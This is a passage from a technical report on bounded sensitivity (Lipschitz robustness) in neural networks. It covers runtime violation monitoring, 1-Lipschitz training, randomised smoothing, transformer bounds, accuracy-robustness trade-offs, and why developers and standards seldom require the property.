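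The problem is still hard when the network's internals are known. Zhou and colleagues note that even a close approximation of the constant is very hard to compute for networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. They say existing methods either scale to large networks without a guarantee or have a guarantee but don't scale. Their own method has a guarantee that also accounts for rounding errors. They see methods with guarantees as a way to check the faster ones on small networks.

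### Monitoring a system in use

Gupta and colleagues ask a more modest question that queries can answer completely. Instead of asking whether a system is robust for all possible inputs, they ask whether it has broken the bound on the inputs it has actually received. A run of inputs x₁ to xₙ satisfies their runtime condition if

for all i and j: if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then D(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ δ

If a run violates this condition, the system is not globally robust, and no later input can undo the violation.

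Their monitor stores every input and output. When a new decision arrives, it searches for earlier inputs within ε of the new one whose outputs differ from the new output by more than δ, and shows any it finds to a human expert. Suppose controller B commands 20% at 35 m, 20% at 20.3 m and 80% at 12 m, and the monitor raises no alarm. B then commands 80% at 19.9 m. The monitor raises an alarm and displays the earlier decision at 20.3 m, because the readings are 0.4 m apart and the commands are 60 percentage points apart.

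This check is a case of fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding all stored points within a given distance of a new one. Gupta and colleagues treat each input-output pair as a point. The distance between two points is the distance between their inputs if their outputs differ by more than δ, and infinite otherwise. The new point's neighbours within ε are then exactly the violations.

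The simplest method compares each new input with every earlier one, so it gets slower as the history grows. Faster methods organise the stored points in an index, but rebuilding the index after every decision would take too long. Gupta and colleagues therefore rebuild it only periodically and search the most recent inputs one by one. They also developed a method that divides the input space into boxes of width ε and looks for neighbours only in the new input's box and adjacent ones. With the maximum norm, they can split the dimensions among processors, because two inputs are close only if they are close in every dimension.

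They tested the monitor on RobustBench image classifiers, using both original and deliberately altered test pictures, and on networks that make decisions about people. The original results table labels all violation rates as percentages, but the image rates must be fractions. They are 0.948 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.196 for the best one, and the search on RobustBench lowers these classifiers' accuracy by similar amounts, 94.78 and 19.97 percentage points. The rates for decisions about people go up to 55.4, so they must be percentages.

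The table below converts the image rates to percentages. The rates for people have two values because the networks came from two earlier studies. The time and memory figures are for the simplest search method.

| Data | Inputs | ε | Violations, base model | Violations, robust model | Time per input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 19.6% | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
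| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 8/255 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 5.5 ms | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 4/255 | 76.7% | 18.6% | 260 ms | 64 GB |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.0%, 2.9% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.3 ms | 0.2 GB |
| Adult (income) | 48,800 | 0.16 | 0.1%, 23.2% | 0.0%, 2.5% | 0.7 ms | 0.3 GB |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 0.16 | 1.8%, 55.4% | 0.2%, 40.6% | 0.3 ms | 0.2 GB |

The robust models had fewer violations wherever the base model had any, but most of them still had some. The two CIFAR-100 rates are close because the base model there had also been trained to resist small changes. The image rates don't measure how often violations happen in ordinary use, because the researchers put the altered pictures into the sequence themselves.

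The amount of computation the monitor needs depends only on the number and size of the inputs, not on the size of the network. The simplest search was the fastest in most of these tests, although a tree-shaped index on 16 processor threads halved the time for CIFAR-10. In a separate speed test with made-up outputs and 10.5 million entries of 12 or 24 numbers each, the box method was fastest when there were few dimensions and ε was large.

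Memory could become a problem because the monitor has to keep every input. It needed 64 GB for 10,000 ImageNet pictures, so a million would need about 6.4 terabytes if memory grew in proportion. Comparing embeddings of 384 numbers instead of pixels reduced search time to 33 milliseconds and memory to 0.4 GB for ImageNet, but the result then depends on the network that produces the embeddings.

An alarm proves that the system broke the stated bound, but not that either output was wrong. The two inputs may lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary that had to fall somewhere, or they may differ in a small detail that should change the answer. The alarm also comes only after the system has produced both outputs, so it may be too late to prevent harm from the first.

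A run without alarms shows only that the recorded inputs contain no violating pair. If a car with controller B never comes within half a metre of the 20 m mark, the monitor will never raise an alarm, even though B is not robust. It will also raise no alarm if no two inputs are within ε of each other, as is likely for a photo service that compares pixels.

Gupta and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used embeddings to compare ordinary pictures with versions altered by effects such as fog or frost. The violation rate usually fell as the effects became more severe. The researchers suspect that severe effects pushed many altered pictures more than ε away from the originals, so the monitor no longer compared them. A monitor should therefore also report how many close pairs it has checked, since it would report zero violations even if it had found no close pairs. Zero violations among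 50,000 close pairs is useful evidence about the inputs the system usually receives.

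## Can a bound be built into a trained system, and at what cost?

Developers can rarely prove through queries alone that a finished system has bounded sensitivity. They can instead train a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance, or add noise to a finished system's inputs and combine its answers. Both methods produce certificates for image classifiers, but they usually reduce accuracy or take more computing time.

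### From a margin to a certificate

A classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so only its scores can have a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the whole list of scores has a constant K in the Euclidean norm. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Kr. The highest score may fall by a while a rival score rises by b, but both changes belong to the same move, so

a² + b² ≤ (Kr)²

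The lead shrinks by a + b. For a given Kr, this sum is largest when a and b both equal Kr/√2, and it is then √2·Kr. The label therefore cannot change as long as

r < margin / (√2·K)

With a margin of 1 and K = 1, no input change smaller than about 0.71 can change the label. A change of that size could lower the highest score by 0.5 and raise another score by 0.5, making them equal.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes only one run of the network, because the margin is part of its normal output. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not enlarge the safe distance, since the margin and K both grow tenfold. A developer needs a known K and margins that are large relative to it.

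### Limiting each layer during training

If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the product of the norms is also at most 1, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Developers can enforce the limit on each layer through the training loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser.

A penalty in the training loss can push each weight matrix W towards being orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. The penalty is proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix. But it trades off against the part of the loss that measures error, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal and the bound is approximate.

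A formula can turn any matrix into one that meets the limit before the layer uses it. The simplest formula divides the matrix by its norm, which is the most it stretches any direction. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.3 becomes one that stretches them by 1 and 0.1. The layer now meets the limit, but a few such layers in a row would lose most of the information in the second direction. Other formulas always produce an orthogonal matrix, which shrinks no direction and so loses no information.

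The optimiser can also start with orthogonal matrices and keep them orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary training step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser removes the part of the step that points out of the set and then follows a curve inside it.

Replacing negative numbers with zero also discards information, so some of these networks sort the numbers in small groups instead. This sorting is 1-Lipschitz, like the sorting programs discussed earlier. According to Brau and colleagues, networks that sort this way can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired, but nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs.

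The constraint K = 1 does not rule out any way of labelling pictures that a network with a finite constant can produce. Dividing that network's scores by its constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same labels. What the constraint limits is the margin, so the training loss has to reward large margins explicitly. One common loss adds a penalty of

√2·K·ε − margin

whenever this is positive. For K = 1 and ε = 36/255, a standard test distance, the target margin is 0.20. A picture with a margin of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing.

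A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant K is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified distance was 0.24.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value of K. A common method for computing a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distance too large. If the true constant is 1.25 and the program computes 1, a margin of 1 gets a certified distance of 0.71 instead of 0.57. Brau and colleagues describe a study that exploited flaws in the published code for Leino and colleagues' method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a distance of 1.58, but a search found more harmful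 changes within that distance than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

### How much accuracy the best networks can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate that reaches a stated distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reported the highest figures at the time for Lipschitz networks on most standard tests. The table compares its best networks with BRONet, a leading network from 2025. Distances are Euclidean, and "plain" means accuracy on unchanged pictures.

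| Pictures | Distance | BRONet, plain | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, plain | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
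| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | not reported | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, building in a bound now lowers accuracy on unchanged images only slightly; the ordinary classifier on RobustBench scores 94.78%. The loss is still large on ImageNet, where LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of unchanged photographs correctly, compared with 78.80% for the best robust classifier listed on RobustBench, which has no certificate.

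The certified distances are also short. A distance of 36/255 allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture to move by 36 steps, or 1,296 of the picture's 3,072 values to move by one step each, but it does not allow all of them to move by one step. RobustBench's usual limit of 8/255 per value allows changes about twelve times as long, so the 81.7% here and the 73.71% on RobustBench do not measure the same thing.

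LipNeXt's gains come partly from size. Its largest ImageNet network has 2 billion parameters, compared with BRONet's 86 million. Hu and colleagues could train it because their optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal with little computation. On the small CIFAR datasets, enlarging the network without adding images raised plain accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the longer distances. Adding computer-generated images to the training data solved this.

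### Choosing K

A developer who allows a larger K usually gets higher accuracy and shorter certified distances. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 with networks that differed only in K. The table also shows the networks' accuracy after AutoAttack searched for harmful changes up to a distance of 0.5. The confidence error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

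| Network | Plain accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | After search at 0.5 | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 23.0% |
| K = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 13.5% |
| K = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2% |
| K = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 1.6% |
| K = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 5.5% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| LiST, larger margins | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2% |
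| No bound, ordinary training | 93.0% | none | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| No bound, trained on altered pictures | 87.0% | none | 61.9% | 7.7% |

The values of K depend on the training loss. Dividing the scores of the K = 128 network by 128 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels or certificates. K matters during training because the loss rewards a lead of a certain size, and a steeper network can reach that lead even when its decision boundary is close to the picture.

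LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, chooses K automatically. After each pass through the training data, it calculates the number T by which to divide the scores so that the network's confidence would match its accuracy. It then divides K by T. If K is 40 and the network is overconfident with T = 1.25, the next K is 32. If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and K rises. On CIFAR-10, K settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same result.

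This removes a manual search, but matching confidence to accuracy does not maximise certified accuracy. The version with larger margins certifies almost twice as many pictures, but its plain accuracy is about ten points lower. The 34.5% figure is also uncertain, because the paper reports 25.8% in another experiment for what appears to be the same setting.

Certificates can greatly understate a network's stability. The K = 128 network has a certificate for under 1% of pictures at a distance of 0.14, yet a strong search for harmful changes at 0.5 left a third of its answers right. The search may have missed some harmful changes, but probably not enough to explain the gap. After the search, the network trained on altered pictures scores almost 19 points higher than LiST, with nearly the same plain accuracy. It loses no accuracy to obtain a proof of stability, but without that proof, a better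 search might still succeed.

### Smoothing a black box with noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's weights. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes many copies of an input and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label.

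If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half, the majority label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, because 99% of a Gaussian distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16.

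Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all black boxes with the same p, the one whose majority label changes after the smallest input move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to that move. In the example, this boundary lies 1.16 units from the input, so 99% of the noisy copies fall on the near side. If the input moves 1 unit towards the boundary, 63% of the copies still get the old label. If it moves 1.2 units, only 47% do, and the majority label changes. Every other black box with the same p keeps its majority label over at least the same distance.

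Smoothing therefore creates a Lipschitz bound using only noise. Brau and colleagues note that, for any black box, Φ⁻¹(p) as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

If an engineer applies this to braking controller B, adding noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 m to copies of a 19 m reading, about 98% of the copies get the command 80%, and the certified distance is 1 m, exactly the distance to the jump. But the majority command still jumps at 20 m. To remove the jump, the engineer has to average the commands instead of taking the most common one. With σ = 0.5 m, the average still changes by up to 23 points within half a metre. With σ = 2.4 m, it changes by just under 5, so the controller passes, but it now commands about 68% at 18 m, where B commanded 80%.

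For image classifiers, the main drawback is computing time. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p, which took 110 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor of the time. Predicting a label without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

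Each certificate also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For 10,000 pictures, that could mean about ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that reducing the risk takes many more samples. However, the risk can also be reduced without more samples if a slightly shorter certified distance is acceptable. If all 100,000 copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified distance is 1.91 at an error chance of one in a thousand and 1.82 at one in a million. The number of samples limits the distance more, since 1,000 unanimous copies certify only 1.23 at the original error chance.

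The black box also has to recognise noisy pictures, which most ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures, and later methods remove the noise with a second network before the classifier sees the picture. More noise can certify longer distances but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, their results were:

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Plain accuracy |
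|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

At a distance of 1, this 2019 smoothed classifier certified 37% of photographs, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026. The comparison is somewhat biased towards smoothing, because its certificates have a small chance of being wrong and the test used only 500 photographs. Even so, a developer who can run the extra queries and accept that chance of error can certify a much larger share of large pictures with smoothing.

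### Why transformers are harder

Current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Their attention layers replace each token's list with a weighted average over the whole text. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

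The simplest version of the proof uses a single number xᵢ for each token. When the layer updates token i, the weight of token j is proportional to

exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ)

where a is a constant that the network learned. If xᵢ is 0, all the weights are equal and the output for that token is the plain average of all the numbers. A small change in xᵢ then shifts weight towards some tokens and away from others, which matters more if their numbers are far apart. At xᵢ = 0, the slope equals a times the variance of the numbers, plus 1 divided by the number of tokens.

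If three tokens have the numbers 0, 100 and −100, and a = 1, the output for the first token is 0. If the first token's number changes to 0.01, the second token gets more than seven times the weight of the third, and the output rises to about 57.5. Replacing 100 and −100 with 1,000 and −1,000 would make the slope a hundred times steeper, and larger numbers would make it steeper still, so no finite K covers every case.

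*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) observes that this hardly matters in practice, because a transformer's input space is finite and therefore bounded. But that guarantees only that some constant exists, however large. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the numbers. Many transformers keep each token's numbers small by rescaling them before the attention layer, but the rescaling itself can greatly amplify small changes when those numbers are nearly equal.

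Kim and colleagues replaced the product xᵢxⱼ with the negative squared distance between two tokens and also restricted the weights, which gave the layer a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. Their bound on this constant in the Euclidean norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of whole transformers throughout training and changed how each layer combines its result with its input. A transformer layer normally adds the two, so even if the result is 1-Lipschitz, each layer can double the network's Lipschitz constant, which could reach 4,096 after twelve layers. If each layer instead outputs 11/12 of its input plus 1/12 of its result, the constant cannot exceed 1.

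This kept the bound low only while the weights stayed small. The table shows how often transformers with 145 million parameters correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

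The network with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed four times as much training text as the one without a bound to reach the same accuracy. Its bound has no practical meaning, since it would allow an input change of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, to change the output by up to 10²⁴⁸. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the true constant is far smaller because the network's internal values stayed small. On a much easier task, predicting text by Shakespeare, a small transformer reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

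Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also describe a certificate for text classifiers that counts edits instead of measuring distances between lists of numbers. Counting edits would make the guarantee easier to understand, but it doesn't solve the problem of attention.

### Must stability cost accuracy?

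The losses in these tables could come from flaws in current methods or from the tasks themselves. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict.

Each input in their task belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class, say, 95% of the time. The other features are weak clues, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below for class −1. If there are 900 weak clues with averages of 0.1 and −0.1, a classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. But shifting every feature by 0.2 toward the opposite class gives the weak clues that class's averages, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of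 the time with or without the shift.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any classifier that errs on a share e of unchanged inputs, accuracy after the worst such change is at most (0.95/0.05)e = 19e. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs can therefore keep at most 19%. The result depends on the classes overlapping enough that a small change makes the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class.

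In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between the closest training pictures with different labels. On CIFAR-10 it was about 0.21 in the maximum norm, or 54/255, nearly seven times the usual limit of 8/255 on input changes.

If different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An input changed by less than r is still closest to its own class, so its label does not change. If the score for each class is the input's distance to that class divided by r, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with stability, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to training methods that fail to make networks smooth or to carry that smoothness over to new pictures.

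The argument proves that such a classifier exists but does not prove that anyone can find it. The classifier depends on the distance to every possible picture of a cat, and a finite collection contains only a few of these. The argument also assumes that pictures outside the collection are as well separated as those in it. Still, it shows that the conflict in the constructed task does not necessarily apply to photographs.

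Even if a stable and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. In figures cited by Brau and colleagues, classifiers trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures needed 300 million generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy after a search for changes that cause errors. Approaching the predicted ceiling of about 90% would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Brau and colleagues also report that doubling the training data for certified networks adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

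### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness can also require a much larger network. Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples with d input numbers each, and fits their labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

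√(n·d / p)

The theorem is named for its starting assumption, isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the inputs and so is unlikely to match random noise in the labels. For one fixed function with constant K, the chance of matching all n noisy labels is about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least nd/K².

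CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 numbers each. About 50,000 parameters are enough in principle to fit the labels, but the formula then gives a constant of at least √3072, or about 55, in units where a typical input has length 1. Reducing the constant to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. The theorem also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the labels contain real noise. Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, in which case fewer parameters could be enough.

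LipNeXt's improvement with size is consistent with the law, and its best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters. But the law gives only a minimum size, so a larger network won't necessarily be smooth. It also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise in its training labels.

A later result by Wu and colleagues drops the assumption of isoperimetry and requires only that the inputs be bounded. The Lipschitz constant must then grow at least as fast as n to the power 1/d. This restriction matters for a controller with five inputs, where a thousand times as many examples raise the minimum constant fourfold. For CIFAR-10 images, the same increase raises it by about 0.2%.

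Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to stability on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address this question for networks that predict a number. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance s², the network's average squared error on the training data is R, and each input can move by up to ρ. They show that the worst-case error on new data exceeds the worst-case error on the training data by at least

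s² − (√R + Kρ)²

If a 1-Lipschitz network fits every training label exactly, an input change of at most ρ = 0.1 moves its output by at most 0.1, so its squared error on the training data stays at or below 0.01. Its error on new data is at least the noise variance, s² = 0.04, because the noise is unpredictable. A network that memorises noise smoothly can therefore look far more stable on its training data than it is on new data.

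More and colleagues use this gap to derive a minimum for K. For all K-Lipschitz functions, the minimum grows with n, as in Wu and colleagues' result. When they consider only functions with small error, which are the ones training selects, the minimum also depends on ρ and on how small the error is.

### Stable networks that training does not find

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) constructed classification problems for which accurate and stable networks provably exist, but proved that any training procedure that fixes the network's architecture in advance produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. This result does not apply to the stable networks because their size varies with the input.

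A fixed 1-Lipschitz network is not a counterexample, because on such a problem it would keep its bound but lose accuracy. Better optimisation or more data would not help either if the architecture stays fixed. They also showed that for some standard training objectives a nearly optimal network exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability above one half.

These theorems concern problems that the three mathematicians designed, and they don't show that recognising photographs or steering aircraft is a problem of that kind. They don't rule out training methods that let the network's size depend on the input. They are also consistent with the certificates above, which guarantee stability only at particular inputs.

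## Why does machine learning practice seldom require the property?

Machine learning researchers do study bounded sensitivity, even if practice seldom requires it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) searched more than 3,000 documents and analysed over 400 papers on images alone. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 highly cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measure some desirable property besides accuracy on the main task. Robustness was the most common, with 44 papers, compared with 19 for fairness.

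If there is neglect, it lies in what developers specify, measure and require before they release a system.

### How strong is the evidence of neglect?

Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, call robustness "under-recognized" compared with goals such as fairness, accountability and safety, which partly depend on it. They want people who see any demonstration of high performance to ask how well that performance holds up under realistic changes. But this is a short position paper, and it gives no count of how many developers already ask this. Its sense of "robustness" is also broader than the (ε, δ) condition and covers any sustained performance when the task or the environment changes.

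Some developers do require something close to the condition. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. Before testing starts, someone must state the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of perturbation, which amounts to choosing δ and ε. An engineer then alters the test data, for example by changing image brightness, and compares the model's performance on the altered and original data. The programme has tried this on welding inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories.

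The procedure is lenient, partly because it compares performance on whole data sets, which can stay the same while many individual outputs change. Also, if a model narrowly misses the target, the engineer may reduce the perturbation until the model passes. This is a good way to measure how much perturbation the model can tolerate, but if the sensor's errors already fix ε, a model that passes only at a smaller perturbation has failed.

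Awadid and Robert cannot publish the detailed results because the industrial cases are confidential. Other companies may also test more than they publish, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company neglects testing or keeps its results secret.

Commercial tools can also check the condition. *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from the software company MathWorks, describes how to check the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. According to the guide, a user "may have" a requirement about the largest output change δ for a given input change ε, depending on the workflow. The user must supply this requirement for the software to check it.

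Research papers offer developers many ways to measure stability but hardly any guidance on which result should block a release. Of the 74 papers in Roth and colleagues' survey, 59 made no recommendation about how to use their measurements when developing a system. Only one gave concrete advice, and it was about fairness in health care.

### What average accuracy rewards

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives one reason why developers may not notice the absence of a bounded-sensitivity requirement. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over all the training data, which allows more mistakes in rare situations in exchange for fewer in common ones.

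The CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench show how strong this incentive can be. The ordinary classifier labels 94.78% of unchanged pictures correctly, but none of the pictures that a search has altered to fool it. The best robust classifier gets 93.68% and 73.71%. If a share s of incoming pictures is altered in this way, the ordinary classifier still has the higher average accuracy as long as

94.78(1 − s) > 93.68(1 − s) + 73.71s

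This holds until s reaches about 1.5%. Random disturbances rarely resemble the altered pictures, so a developer who expects no attacks and cares only about average accuracy should choose the ordinary classifier.

The choice changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If an error on an altered picture does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust classifier becomes the better choice once more than about one picture in 6,700 is altered. The National Academies recommend training methods that account for differences in harm by setting stricter accuracy targets for dangerous scenarios than for harmless ones. They conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because the components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

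Ordinary test scores don't show whether a model is stable either. D'Amour and colleagues (2022), cited by Roth and colleagues, found that models with equal test accuracy can differ greatly in their behaviour on individual inputs and in properties that the test data do not reflect. Controllers A and D are an extreme case. They differ only between 31.41 m and 31.42 m, where D has a spike, so they get the same score on any test set of whole-centimetre readings.

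D'Amour and colleagues recommend using additional requirements to choose between such models. Roth and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what to do when the requirements conflict. For example, one model may be steadier under noise and another under changes in brightness, so someone has to decide which matters more.

### A requirement about inputs nobody collected

Engineers traditionally write a specification for each component. According to the National Academies, the specification for a trained component is a set of training examples. A customer ordering a conventional braking controller can write the 5-point tolerance into the contract, but to train a network, engineers supply recorded distances and the right command for each.

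*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) argues that a network cannot learn robustness from such data alone. The (ε, δ) condition covers every input within ε of a given one, and most of those inputs are not in the data set. Suppose the data contain a command of 80% at 10 m and 76% at 12 m. A network can fit both examples perfectly whether it commands 78% or 20% at 11 m.

The National Academies similarly argue that safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Under this assumption, a network given an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. The Academies add that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this.

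"Cannot learn" goes slightly too far, because training may happen to produce a smooth function. But fitting the examples does not require a smooth function, and the examples do not show whether training has produced one. A developer can add altered copies of the examples to the data, which Komendantskaya counts as a partial solution. To do so, the developer must decide which alterations to include and what the network should output for them, and these decisions are already part of a specification.

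Komendantskaya traces the problem to a division of labour in which programmers worked from specifications, while machine learning took over tasks for which people had examples but no general algorithm. This plausibly explains why many machine learning developers do not think of writing a specification, though Komendantskaya offers no data on how they work.

Even a developer who writes the condition down must translate it for the training program. Training reduces a number, the loss, in many small steps, so the condition has to become a number that falls gradually as the network comes closer to meeting it. Researchers have proposed several translations, called differentiable logics, but Komendantskaya reports that none yet has all the desired properties. Much of the difficulty comes from translating the phrase "for all x". In one candidate, Gödel logic, a statement about all inputs is only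 as true as its least true case. This preserves correct reasoning about "for all", but some of the logic's operations are discontinuous, so it is unsuitable for training in small steps.

### Missing distances and expensive proofs

The requirement also needs a distance measure, and open-ended tasks have no agreed one. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) notes that engineers can specify global properties for a collision-avoidance system because each input has a meaning and a range of valid values. A single pixel has no such meaning, and the National Academies likewise see no clear way to specify formally that a picture contains a car. Wang and colleagues find that researchers do not agree on a definition of global robustness and have few effective methods for measuring it.

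The usual notion of a small change also depends on human perception. *On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems* observes that people expect changes they cannot perceive to have no effect on the result. This reason for keeping the change small does not apply when one machine sends data to another, because nobody looks at the data. A sensor's known error can still set ε, but many data streams have no such figure.

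Proofs of stability are difficult to produce, and they also reduce accuracy. The National Academies point out that formal methods cover only restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Komendantskaya adds that the verification programs themselves contain bugs and rounding errors that can undermine their proofs. Checking such a program directly is nearly infeasible, so researchers have built verifiers that output evidence for each proof, which a much simpler program can check. Awadid and Robert note that existing methods require expertise in machine learning algorithms, which the systems engineers responsible for the whole product may not have.

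These drawbacks explain why developers seldom ask for proofs, but not why they would skip a simple test. Running a classifier on five altered copies of each of 10,000 pictures takes 50,000 runs, half as many as Cohen and colleagues used to certify a single photograph.

The lack of a general distance between texts only partly excuses not requiring the property, because some tests don't need one. The draft ISO/IEC standard mentioned earlier gives examples that don't need correct answers either. A tester can swap neighbouring letters, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check whether the classifier's label changes. Comparing outputs is still difficult for systems that write long answers.

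Human supervision may also have reduced the demand for stability. Jensen and colleagues observe that automated systems have often performed well on narrow tasks but been unexpectedly brittle, and that human supervisors served as the fail-safe. If a doctor checks every diagnosis, an occasional jump in the output does less harm. Jensen and colleagues warn that this protection is weakening, because supervisors increasingly cannot understand why a system gives a certain output or predict which changes will affect it.

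### What standards and law ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives background on existing methods. Its section on mathematical proofs covers two properties. Interpolation stability applies to networks that estimate a number, and concerns how far the estimate can stray as the input varies. Maximum stable space is the largest region around an input in which the network resists perturbations. Controller B, for example, commands 80% at 12 m and still does so if the reading changes by less than 8 m.

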